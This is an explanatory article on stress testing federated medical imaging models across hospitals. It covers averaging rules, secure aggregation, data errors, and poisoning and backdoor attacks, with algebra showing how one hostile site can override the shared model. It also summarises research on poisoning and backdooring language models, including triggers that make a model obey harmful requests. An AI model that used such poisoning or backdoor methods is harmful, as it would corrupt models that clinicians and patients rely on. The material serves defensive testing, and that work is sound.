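# Stress testing federated medical models against rare events, bad site data and adversarial inputs

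## How hospitals train a shared model and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions, which exchange model parameters but keep their own records. It began with mobile phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on people's typed messages and photographs without copying them into a data centre. Hospitals have a similar problem. A model that reads X-rays needs examples from many kinds of patients and scanners, but privacy law or contracts often prevent hospitals from pooling their X-rays.

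Federated learning seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 160 articles that compared decentralised training with other approaches. In that review, pooled training did better than decentralised training in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on a decision threshold, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk. Decentralised models did better than models trained at a single institution in 83% of the comparisons on accuracy.

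Nobody in a federation can see all the data to check it, so a mistake at one hospital can end up in the model that every hospital uses. Stress testing is meant to find such damage before it reaches patients. Testers plant faults, feed the model rare or manipulated cases, overload the system and record what happens.

### One training round

In an invented example, ten hospitals, called sites, each hold 10,000 chest X-rays for training and take 20,000 new ones a year. They want a model that flags pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air between the lung and the chest wall stops the lung from expanding. A server called the coordinator sends the shared model to the sites and combines what they send back.

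A round starts when the coordinator sends the current global model to the sites. Each site then trains the model on its own X-rays. The software scores a small batch of images, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. With batches of 50 images and five passes through the data, a hospital in the example makes 1,000 of these adjustments per round. It sends the resulting change in parameters, called its update, to the coordinator, which combines the ten updates into a new global model and starts the next round. In McMahan and colleagues' method for phones, the server picks a random fraction of devices for each round. Ten hospitals would normally all take part. This is cross-silo federated learning, the term Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025) use in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* for training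 among a few trusted institutions with large, curated datasets.

In synchronous training, the coordinator waits for the sites' updates before combining them, while asynchronous training lets each site send its update when it is ready. Abid, Benkaddour and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Federated Learning in Medical Image Analysis* that the asynchronous approach reduces communication but may mix in stale updates and reduce accuracy.

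The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the model as site k has retrained it, nₖ is the number of training records at site k, n is the total across all sites, and w′ is the new global model. Because the weights nₖ/n add up to one, the same rule also works on the updates. If w is the model that the coordinator sent out and Δₖ = wₖ − w is the update of site k, then

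w′ = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

In the example, every hospital has a weight of 10,000/100,000, or one tenth. If one hospital had 100,000 X-rays and the other nine still had 10,000 each, its weight would be 100,000/190,000, or about 53%. The formula accounts for the quantity of a site's data but not its quality, so one large site can steer the average even if its data is bad. McMahan and colleagues knew that devices might send corrupted updates but considered the problem outside the scope of their work.

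The coordinator begins every round by sending all sites the same model, because averaging can fail when models start from different parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

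### Differences between sites

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners, labelling habits and mix of diseases. Papers call these differences heterogeneity and often describe the data as "non-IID", meaning not independent and identically distributed. McMahan and colleagues make this precise by comparing f(w), the average error of a model w over all records, with Fₖ(w), its average error over the records of site k. If records were assigned to sites at random, Fₖ would equal f on average, and training at each site would generally improve the model for every site. Without random assignment, Fₖ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f, so a site may improve the model for its own patients and make it worse for the rest.

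Hospitals' data can differ even when their class counts are equal. *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (2026) describes a federation whose two sites defined iron deficiency by the same threshold of ferritin, a protein that reflects iron stores. One site screened blood donors and the other tested and monitored hospital patients, so the same label came from different clinical situations. Similarly, one hospital's X-rays labelled as pneumothorax might come mostly from the emergency department, and another's from follow-up of patients who already have a chest drain. A model could then partly learn to recognise drains.

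McMahan and colleagues found FedAvg robust to unbalanced and non-IID data across five model architectures and four datasets. *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of privacy technologies, reports that FedAvg performs worse on such data. Both findings can be true, because a model can train successfully overall and still perform poorly at one hospital. Testers therefore need the score at each site as well as the average.

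### How secure aggregation works

Keeping records at each hospital does not make them entirely private. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, points out that an attacker with access to the global model and the successive updates may be able to reconstruct or infer a site's data. Secure aggregation reduces that risk by using cryptography to hide each site's update from the coordinator, who sees only the sum.

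A common design hides each site's update with random masks that cancel when the updates are added. Every pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its update and the other subtracts. For example, hospitals A, B and C might have true updates of 3, 5 and −2 for a single parameter. A and B share the secret 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 25. Hospital A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, hospital B sends 5 − 40 + 25 = −10, and hospital C sends −2 − 17 − 25 = −44. The coordinator adds the three messages and gets 6, the sum of the true updates, although no message resembles the update behind it.

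Real protocols do this for millions of parameters at once, using arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, so that a masked value on its own looks random. Each site multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it, which keeps the FedAvg weights correct. If a site loses its connection halfway, some masks no longer cancel, so the protocols also let the remaining sites recover the missing secrets together. The masks hide faulty updates too, so secure aggregation conflicts with any defence that screens updates one by one.

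### Four ways for the model to go wrong

Even without secure aggregation, a coordinator sees little. In FLIP, the open-source platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe, only model updates, total patient counts, a few performance figures per round and execution logs leave a hospital. Hatherley and colleagues argue that medical federated learning adds a new layer of opacity, "federation opacity", to models already hard to interpret. Who can notice a fault depends on where it enters.

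Unintentional data errors enter at a site, before training starts or whenever somebody changes the software that prepares the data. In one of FLIP's example applications, a preprocessing step fed radiographs to the model sideways. Every reported score fell, but no program raised an error. The developers now compare each example's preprocessing with the raw image data whenever anyone changes the catalogue. Staff at the hospital concerned are best placed to catch such a mistake because they can open the images next to their labels. The hospital's own test score may not reveal it. If an export script at one of the ten hospitals swaps the labels for one scanner, it probably swaps them in that hospital's test images too, and a model that has learned the error will look accurate there.

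An attacker can swap the same labels on purpose, which is a form of poisoning. An attacker who controls a site can corrupt its data, interfere with its local training or degrade the whole training process, which is called a Byzantine attack. This can happen in any round. McWeeney considers a malicious insider at an academic medical centre unlikely and worries more about federations with external partners. This judgement is based on governance experience, not a count of incidents, but it gives a test team a reasonable idea of where to start. The hospital's security staff might notice the intrusion, and the coordinator might notice a strange update if it can see each site's updates separately. The other nine hospitals see only the combined model, and they also have to trust the coordinator. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 security advisory on the federated client of MONAI, an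 open-source toolkit for medical imaging. According to the advisory, a compromised coordinator could run its own code at the sites.

Hospitals may have few or no examples of a rare event in their training data. Suppose that one chest X-ray in 10,000 shows some unusual form of pneumothorax. If each hospital trains on 10,000 images, it will have one example on average, but about 37% of hospitals will by chance have none. The ten hospitals will together see about 20 such patients a year. Advocates of federated learning, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, expect it to produce models that are sensitive to rare diseases. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, because when each site sees an event only once or twice, nobody can gather the scattered cases into one set and rebalance the training around them. The advocates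 have a point, since the cases still contribute to the updates, but a single image among 10,000 contributes very little, and no one can compare the ten or so images to see what they have in common.

If a condition is missing from the training data, no error message will reveal it, and neither will a test set that also lacks the condition. A clinician who knows the condition could ask whether the data contain it. The coordinator could also ask each site for a count of cases, but platforms such as FLIP apply a disclosure threshold to these queries to protect patients, and such thresholds tend to suppress the small counts that matter here.

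Adversarial inputs reach the model after training, when a hospital is already using it. For example, someone alters an X-ray, perhaps too slightly for a person to see, and the model misses a collapsed lung. This can happen even when the training data and all the updates are clean. The coordinator is not involved, so the radiologist who reads the same X-ray and the staff who secure the path between scanner and model must detect the attack. Federation increases the exposure in one respect, because all ten hospitals hold the same model and an attacker can use what they learn from one hospital's copy against the other nine.

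### From simulation to hospitals

Most published medical federations are simulations. Researchers divide a single dataset among simulated hospitals and train as if the data could not be combined. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale to keep readers from mistaking these simulations for real federation. Level 0 is training at one institution. Level 1 splits a single dataset artificially, and level 2 gathers data from several hospitals before splitting it again. Real federation begins at level 3, where separate institutions keep their data and exchange updates after considerable manual setup. Level 4 adds standard data formats and more automation, and level 5 is continuous learning inside live clinical systems.

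Reviews that count real deployments find few. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a review that found real-world deployment in ten of 107 healthcare studies, Santos and Keane cite a share of 5.2%, and *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* gives 13%. *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* reports a higher share, nine of 22 studies, but it counts any use of real data from several sites, a looser condition than live training between them. The definitions differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The first three put the share of genuine federations at roughly between one study in twenty and one in eight, and all four leave out hospitals that use a federated model without publishing.

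The number of hospitals in a project can also mislead, because a hospital may have installed the software without having helped train a model. Garcia-Dias and colleagues check the best-known projects for this difference. The German network RACOON has its platform at 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used 582 CT scans from six. CODA, in Québec, runs analyses on real patient data but has demonstrated federated learning only in simulation. The clear exception is FeTS, a brain-tumour project that trained a model on 6,314 cases from 71 sites. The FLIP team's own run between Britain and Thailand used a real network but synthetic chest X-rays, including some showing pneumothorax.

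Governments have begun to build national systems. In Taiwan, 16 hospitals (four medical centres and their branches) had completed a trial run of federated computing when the health ministry launched its platform in January 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *衛福部啟動高算力暨聯邦學習平台 16家醫院完成聯邦運算試行*. The minister said the platform could later extend to nearly 100 regional hospitals (林, 2026, *衛福部拚AI模式開發！啟用「跨國聯邦學習平台」 促成台泰合作*). Neither article names a model or gives a result, so the trial is evidence that the hospitals can connect and compute, but not yet evidence of how good their models are. In Europe, seven hospitals are testing the DataTools4Heart cardiology platform with real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (September 2026).

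Real networks also contain parts that a simulation would be unlikely to include. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a federation between the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg and the university hospital in Utrecht for planning radiotherapy in children. Firewalls blocked them from communicating directly, so in every round Heidelberg uploaded its model to a cloud drive, and a stand-in client inside the Utrecht network fetched it for the coordinator. The new global model returned the same way.

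## Why one bad site can damage the shared model

FedAvg computes a weighted average, and a single extreme value can drag an average anywhere. Take one parameter of the pneumothorax model. In some round, nine of the ten hospitals train honestly and each sends an update of +1 for that parameter, while the tenth sends −9. Each hospital has a weight of one tenth, so the combined update is

(9 × 1 − 9) / 10 = 0

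The parameter doesn't move, so the work of the other nine hospitals has no effect on it. If the tenth hospital sends −19 instead, the combined update is −1, and the parameter moves as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one.

### Why changing the weights does not help

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). As Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *GuardFed*, no linear combination of updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant, meaning one that may send anything. A linear combination multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds the results, as FedAvg does.

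The proof takes one line of algebra. Let λₖ be the weight of site k and Δₖ its update, and let U be the combined update that an attacker at site 10 wants. The attacker sends

Δ₁₀ = (U − λ₁Δ₁ − … − λ₉Δ₉) / λ₁₀

The contributions of the other nine sites then cancel, and the sum equals U. To get −5 in the example, the attacker sends (−5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = −59. The calculation works for every parameter at once, so the attacker could in principle replace the whole global model. It fails only if λ₁₀ is zero, in which case the coordinator ignores the site. If the coordinator gives a suspect site a smaller weight, the attacker only has to send a larger number.

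To hit U exactly, the attacker has to know the other nine updates, which a hospital normally does not see, but a rough guess gets close. An attacker who expects +1.2 from each of the others, when they send +1, sends −60.8 and gets −5.18 instead of −5.

The theorem covers only linear rules. Nonlinear rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need their own tests. The median of the ten updates, for example, is +1 whatever the tenth hospital sends. The theorem also doesn't address whether the coordinator would notice a bad update. An update of −59 among nine of +1 is easy to spot if the coordinator can look at each update, but can't be spotted directly under secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

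A large hospital can cancel the other sites' updates without sending an extreme value. If the tenth site has 100,000 records and the other nine have 10,000 each, an update of −0.9 from the tenth cancels their +1, because 100,000 × 0.9 equals 90,000 × 1. That update is smaller in magnitude than the honest ones, and only its sign looks odd. Hospitals have different patients, so an odd sign on one parameter could easily have an innocent cause.

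### Honest mistakes with the same effect

Any of this can happen by accident. Suppose the tenth hospital has 10,000 records but reports 100,000, because somebody typed an extra zero or counted every exported file instead of every examination. Its weight rises from 10% to 53%, the same as if it had 100,000 records, and the weight of each other hospital drops to about 5%.

The wrong count does no harm as long as the tenth hospital's update resembles the rest. If all ten send +1, the average is +1 under any weights. But suppose the tenth hospital's patients differ, and its honest update is −0.5. With correct counts, the combined update is (9 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.85. With the wrong count, it is (90,000 − 50,000) / 190,000, or about 0.21. Although every update was correct, the other nine hospitals now get a model fitted largely to the tenth hospital's patients.

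Mixed-up units can do more damage than the attacker in the opening example. Suppose the hospitals also train a very small model with one parameter, w, which turns a blood glucose reading x into a score w·x. A reading of 5 mmol/L should give a score of 1, so the right value of w is 0.2, and training starts from 0.1. For a patient with this reading, a training step changes w in proportion to (1 − w·x)·x. At nine hospitals, this expression equals (1 − 0.5) × 5 = +2.5. The tenth hospital exports its readings in mg/dL, the unit common in the United States, so the same blood sample reads 90 and the expression equals (1 − 9) × 90 = −720. The average across the ten hospitals is about −70, which moves w far in the wrong direction.

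Training software usually rescales its inputs, which removes this unit error if each hospital subtracts its own mean and divides by its own spread. The error remains if all hospitals use one shared mean and spread, although that design is tidier in other respects.

Swapped labels do their damage more slowly. For a model that outputs a probability p, the standard training step pushes an image's score in proportion to the label minus p, where the label is 1 for pneumothorax and 0 for none. Suppose ten hospitals each have the same number of clear pneumothoraces and take one training step per round, but one hospital has swapped its labels. Early on, when p is 0.5, nine hospitals push by +0.5 and the tenth by −0.5. The average is +0.4, so the model still learns in the right direction, but a little more slowly. By the time p reaches 0.9, the nine push by only +0.1 each and the tenth by −0.9. These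 pushes add up to zero, so the model gets stuck at 90% on images where it should be nearly certain.

If the software flags everything above 50%, nobody will see a difference. But adding the wrong record count lowers the share of weight behind the correct labels from 90% to 90,000/190,000, about 47%, and the model's output settles there. Because this is below the threshold, the software misses a clear pneumothorax at all ten hospitals after two clerical errors at one of them.

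For the same reason, rare conditions are especially vulnerable to one site's errors. Only ten training images in the whole federation might show an unusual form of pneumothorax, and one hospital might by chance hold six of them. If it mislabels those six, only four of the ten labels for that form are correct, even though the hospital has just a tenth of the weight and 9,994 of its labels are right.

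### Why average accuracy barely moves

Suppose the ten hospitals set aside 100,000 test images, ten of which show the rare form, and the model is 95% accurate. If the model goes from finding all ten to missing all ten, its accuracy drops to 94.99%. Chance alone moves an accuracy measured on 100,000 images by about 0.14 percentage points either way, more than ten times the size of that drop. Looking only at patients with pneumothorax helps only a little. If 2,000 of the test images show any form of pneumothorax, ten new misses lower the share that the model finds by half a percentage point.

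A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of an X-ray. It can leave the model's average test score unchanged, and test scores cannot reveal it if no test image has the mark.

A model can learn a false rule without getting worse at its ordinary work. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why with a thought experiment about a simple text classifier that gives every phrase a weight and adds up the weights of the phrases in a text. During training, each text adjusts the trigger phrase's weight in proportion to how often the phrase occurs in it, so a text without the phrase doesn't adjust that weight at all. Clean records that lack the phrase therefore cannot undo what the model learned from the poisoned ones, and learning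 about the trigger need not change the other weights much.

Large neural networks are more complex, but they behave similarly in experiments. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to judge the tone of texts, and planted 100 wrongly labelled examples that mentioned a chosen name. On new kinds of task, a model with 3 billion parameters then judged 92.8% of negative texts with that name to be positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. In a broader experiment, which made models fail at any task when the name appeared, the poisoned model scored 47.4 on inputs without the name and an unpoisoned model scored 46.2, so a tester who compared only those scores would have picked the poisoned model.

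*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures to distinguish a backdoor from general damage. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measure for inputs with a feature similar to the trigger, and shows how narrowly the backdoor responds. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, both accuracies stayed high while the attack worked. A tester will not find a backdoor this precise by trying marks that only look like the trigger.

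Averages can also hide harm to one group of patients. Li and colleagues study attackers who flip a sensitive attribute, such as the recorded sex, in a site's training data so that the model treats groups differently. They measure the damage by comparing the share of true cases the model finds in each group. For example, a model might find 85% of cases among both men and women, and later find 95% among men and 75% among women. If the two groups have equal numbers of cases, its overall figure is still 85%.

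### Are a few hundred records enough?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026, makes a much bolder claim about how little an attacker needs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, whatever the size of the dataset, typically with an attack success rate of at least 60%. In their main example, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 records each, and an insider at one of them plants 250 poisoned records. That is 0.025% of the million records, which they think is too small a share for statistical checks to detect.

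The poisoning is much easier to see at the institution where it happens. A 2025 preprint of *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* gives the local share as 1.25%, or one record in 80. A random sample of 400 of the hospital's own records would contain about five poisoned ones, though a reviewer might not recognise them. Wan and colleagues also tested poisoned examples with correct labels, chosen to pass human review, and 100 of these still made the model misjudge 55.6% of the targeted texts.

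Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They also fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

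This careful study undermines the idea that a large dataset dilutes bad records until they are harmless, but it does not establish that 250 is the number needed for every attack or model. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more examples. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. All the models they tested were language models, and none were medical.

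The rest of the support is weaker than the range of "100 to 500" suggests. Wan and colleagues' 100 examples were among roughly 5,000 training examples, so they made up about 2% of the data, which is not a tiny share. The attack worked on 92.8% of targeted texts after ten passes through the data, but on only 21.4% after two. For medical imaging, Abtahi and colleagues list laboratory benchmarks built on general photograph collections, plus "some medical imaging datasets" that their table does not name. One row of the table covers language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters with 250 to 500 poisoned samples, but it cites Wan and colleagues, who used different models and sample numbers. The figures look like those of Souly and colleagues, except that the row gives training sets of at most 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) and Souly and colleagues used at least 6 billion.

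The most relevant row is the only one on federated learning. It lists an attack success rate of at least 60% from 250 poisoned samples at one malicious site, in a simulated federation with 10,000 records per site. The journal version again cites Wan and colleagues, but they ran no federated experiment and mention federated learning only in discussing related work. The preprint also cites three supplementary references, so the result may come from one of those, but the table does not show which. Even if the result is accurate, it comes from one simulation of a language model, which is too little evidence for setting a safety limit for an X-ray model.

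The finding also may not carry over to federations unchanged. Ordinary training uses each record once per pass, so in the simple text classifier, 250 poisoned records push the trigger's weight equally far per pass whether they sit among 10,000 clean records or a million. Abtahi and colleagues reason similarly when they count 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes. In FedAvg, however, the coordinator multiplies each site's update by that site's weight in the average. If one of 50 equally weighted hospitals holds the poisoned records, the other 49 send nearly zero for the trigger's weight, and the average keeps only a fiftieth of the poisoned hospital's push.

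Repetition can make up for this dilution. If each hospital makes five passes per round, the poisoned hospital has made 250 passes after 50 rounds. A fiftieth of that is five, about as many as in Abtahi and colleagues' estimate for ordinary training. An attacker who controls the hospital's training software as well as its records doesn't need to wait, because they can multiply the update by 50 before sending it, following the same algebra as Blanchard and colleagues. This calculation crudely assumes that each pass has the same effect as the model learns, so only an experiment on the actual model can show how many rounds an attack needs. But it suggests that a simulated attack's failure after five rounds is weak evidence of safety, and that testers should test separately for an insider who can edit records and one who can edit updates.

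### How large a hostile share is realistic

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue that published attacks on federated learning assume far more hostile participants than anyone could control in a real system, and that under realistic conditions federated learning is highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation. This is persuasive for phones, because if 10% of participants in a network of ten million were hostile, as in some experiments, the attacker would have to control a million phones.

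Hospital federations are small enough that even one hostile site makes up a share that would be unrealistic for phones. If sites count equally, one hostile site is 10% of a ten-hospital federation and 2% of a 50-hospital one. It would be 1.4% of FeTS, the brain-tumour project with 71 sites, and half of a federation between Heidelberg and Utrecht. The sceptics' result is also only partly reassuring for a medical federation, because it concerns attacks that lower accuracy in general, not backdoors, and it depends on the coordinator using some defence, which plain FedAvg lacks.

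Still, the sceptics have a point about how likely a bad site is, which is a separate question from how much of the federation it would control. Hospitals are known institutions that sign contracts, and McWeeney's judgement that a malicious insider at an academic medical centre is unlikely seems reasonable. An attacker can buy or infect phones in bulk, but cannot easily take control of many radiology departments.

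Honest faults, by contrast, become more likely as a federation adds sites. Suppose, for illustration, that each hospital has a 1% chance per year of introducing a serious data error. The chance that at least one hospital does so in a given year is about 10% with ten hospitals and about 39% with 50. The pattern is the same for other error rates. Each hospital's weight also shrinks from 10% to 2%, which reduces the effect of a swapped label but does little against a wrong unit that inflates an update several hundredfold. Most faults in a larger federation should therefore be milder, but an occasional one will still be severe.

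### No documented attack so far

Abtahi and colleagues document no deliberate poisoning of a medical federation. All eight of their attack scenarios are hypothetical, including the one in which a compromised hospital teaches a shared pathology model to misclassify rare cancers. They give none of the eight their top confidence grade, which requires direct support from studies relevant to health care. They grade the federated scenario "medium", which means that studies in related fields support it. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi, who works at the university, answers "No" when asked whether such attacks are currently happening in health care.

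That is one researcher's answer, not the result of an investigation, so it cannot rule out an attack that nobody has noticed or published. Few medical federations are live, and a successful attack on one would look much like ordinary error. At least one real accidental fault is on record, in which a preprocessing step in FLIP turned radiographs sideways. A team with limited time therefore has good reason to test for accidental faults first.

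The time before a fault is noticed is also an estimate. Abtahi and colleagues suggest 6 to 12 months in many settings and more than a year in a federation. They describe these times as expert judgement and say in a footnote to the preprint that no direct measurement is available for one of them.

A rough calculation makes delays of that order plausible for a hospital working alone. Each of the ten hospitals sees about two patients a year with the unusual form of pneumothorax. Suppose a sound model misses 30% of these patients and a damaged one misses them all. A sound model would miss four in a row less than 1% of the time, so four misses in a row would justify an alarm. A single hospital would need about two years to see four such patients, even if its radiologists recorded every miss. If the ten hospitals kept one shared list of misses, they would need about ten weeks.

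## Writing the test plan: threats, measures and pass marks

A trained model can be scored in dozens of ways, so after the tests a team can nearly always find a score that looks good. Finishing a written plan before the first test prevents this. In the plan, the team decides what the model is for and what harm it could do, how many hospitals may be faulty or hostile, what an attacker knows and controls, and which scores count. The team then sets a gate for each phase, which is a pass-or-fail condition the model must meet before the next phase begins.

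### Intended use and worst harm

Suppose the ten hospitals want the pneumothorax model to sort the reading list. Flagged X-rays move to the top, and a radiologist still reads every X-ray, so a miss delays the diagnosis. If a hospital instead let the model clear X-rays that nobody else would read, a miss could send a patient home with a collapsed lung. That use would need a separate plan with stricter pass marks, even though the model is the same.

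Sorting does the most harm when the model misses a large pneumothorax. Flagged X-rays move ahead of that patient's, so the patient waits longer than they would in an unsorted list. The plan therefore needs a pass mark for sensitivity, the share of pneumothoraces that the model finds, which machine-learning papers call recall.

False alarms do harm too, because they push other urgent X-rays down the list. Each hospital takes 20,000 X-rays a year. If 2% of them (400) show a pneumothorax, a model that finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 360 + 980 = 1,340 flags a year. That is nearly four a day, and about one in four is real. If the model wrongly flags 20% of the rest, a hospital gets almost twelve flags a day, of which about one in twelve is real, and staff may stop treating a flag as urgent.

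### How many hospitals may fail at once

A threat model is a written list of the faults and attacks that the tests cover and those they leave out. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unexpected outputs, either of which can affect the model, its training data or the inputs it receives in use. A team that lists only attacks will miss faults such as swapped labels and wrong units, which are more likely.

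One hostile site is a reasonable assumption for the ten hospitals. An attack by two hospitals working together is far less likely, but the plan should list it as untested, because a defence that withstands one hostile site may fail against two.

Accidental faults need a different count, based on the largest group of hospitals that could fail together. If each of the ten hospitals had a 1% chance of a fault in a given year and faults were independent, two or more would be faulty in the same year only about 0.4% of the time. But hospitals often buy the same software. If three of them use the same program to export X-rays and labels, one bad update could swap the labels at all three, which together have 30% of the weight. To find the largest such group, the team should ask each hospital which scanners, export programs and labelling tools it uses. If the hospitals differ in size, the team should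 also plant faults at the largest one, because its errors have the most weight.

### What an attacker knows and controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks for voluntary use, in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which makes it a convenient checklist for a threat model.

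People within one hospital can have very different capabilities. A clerk may be able to edit only records, while an administrator of the training software could send any update. Someone outside the federation might be able to alter an X-ray on its way from the scanner to the model, which would affect one patient at a time.

Every hospital in a federation receives the full model in every round, so the test plan should assume that a hostile insider has an exact copy and can try out attacks on it in private. Security researchers call this white-box access. The insider normally can't see the other hospitals' records or updates. An outsider may have only black-box access, which here means seeing only whether the model flags an X-ray.

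The attacker's goal determines what the team has to measure. A backdoor can leave the ordinary scores unchanged, so the team has to measure the attack success rate on images that contain the trigger. An attacker who wants staff to ignore the model could make it raise many false alarms, which would show up in the ordinary scores.

The example plan does not cover a hostile coordinator. A coordinator can replace the whole model, so no method of combining updates protects against this threat, and the hospitals need a separate security review. The plan also does not cover attempts to reconstruct patient data from updates, which need privacy tests.

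### Why the average is not enough

If a model finds 92% of pneumothoraces at each of nine hospitals and 72% at a tenth, its average across the hospitals is still a respectable 90%. A plan should therefore set a pass mark for worst-site performance, the score at the hospital where the model does worst.

Naseer and Butt (2026), in *MedFL-Stress*, designed a stress test around this measure. They used BraTS 2020, a public collection of brain scans with tumours outlined by experts, and divided the patients among four simulated hospitals. The first hospital kept its original images. To imitate different scanners, they changed the contrast at the second, changed the brightness at the third, and added noise and blur at the fourth. They then trained a model to outline the tumours and measured its Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum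 of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the Dice score is 0.8.

FedAvg had the highest mean Dice score of the three federated methods in the paper, 0.816, but scored only 0.731 at the worst hospital. Naseer and Butt give the gap between the best and worst hospitals as 0.085. A model trained on pooled data had a mean of 0.832, but they do not report its score at each hospital, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from federated training and how much from other causes, such as noisy or distorted images that may be harder for any model to outline. In a simulation, the tester can train a pooled model and compare its score with the federated model's at each hospital.

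Naseer and Butt favour FedBN. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using a running mean and variance, and FedBN keeps these statistics at each hospital instead of averaging them. They found that FedBN raised the worst hospital's score from 0.731 to 0.766 and reduced the gap from 0.085 to 0.050, while the mean score fell only from 0.816 to 0.811. They write that this trade "seems like an obvious choice" where fairness matters.

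However, each score comes from a single training run. Naseer and Butt used only one seed, the number that determines random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the images. They acknowledge that repeated runs are still needed to confirm the ranking of the methods.

Contradictions in the paper's numbers cast more doubt on that result than the single seed does. For FedAvg, the paper gives 0.8159 as both the mean score and the best hospital's score. Both can be right only if all four hospitals scored the same, but the worst scored 0.7309. The paper also gives a best-to-worst gap for each of three tumour regions: 0.106, 0.079 and 0.038. These average 0.074, not the 0.049 printed beside them. The gap in the overall score can't exceed that average, because the best hospital overall can't beat the worst by more than the full gap in any region, yet the paper reports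 an overall gap of 0.085. More seeds would not have fixed these contradictions, so a reviewer should check whether a paper's tables agree before trusting its ranking of methods.

Even with consistent tables, teams still need repeated runs. Suppose the worst hospital's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a team trains each of two methods once, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between them. With five runs each, chance could still produce differences up to about 0.03, so FedBN's reported gain of 0.035 would be only modest evidence. The team should also record which hospital came last in each run. If the same hospital comes last every time, its data is probably the cause.

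The worst of ten scores also tends to be low by chance. Suppose a model truly finds 90% of pneumothoraces at every hospital, and each hospital tests it on 200 of them. Chance moves each hospital's score by about two percentage points either way, and the lowest of the ten averages around 87%. This model would almost always fail if the pass mark were 90% at every hospital.

### Why AUC is not enough

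Many medical papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to three X-rays that show pneumothorax, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three that don't. Its AUC is 1, and with a threshold of 0.5 it finds all three patients with pneumothorax. If a fault halves every score, the AUC is still 1, but the highest score is now 0.45, so the model misses all three patients at the same threshold.

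Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*. Their task was not diagnosis but detecting abnormal behaviour in connected devices, including medical ones, from records such as network traffic and patient-monitoring alerts. They trained one model on pooled data and another with FedAvg across ten simulated sites, two of which held the medical-device data. Both models had an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold of 0.5, the pooled model detected 99.3% of the 15,420 abnormal records and missed 101, while the federated model detected 53.0% and missed 7,246. The federated model raised 14 false alarms, compared with 484 for the pooled model.

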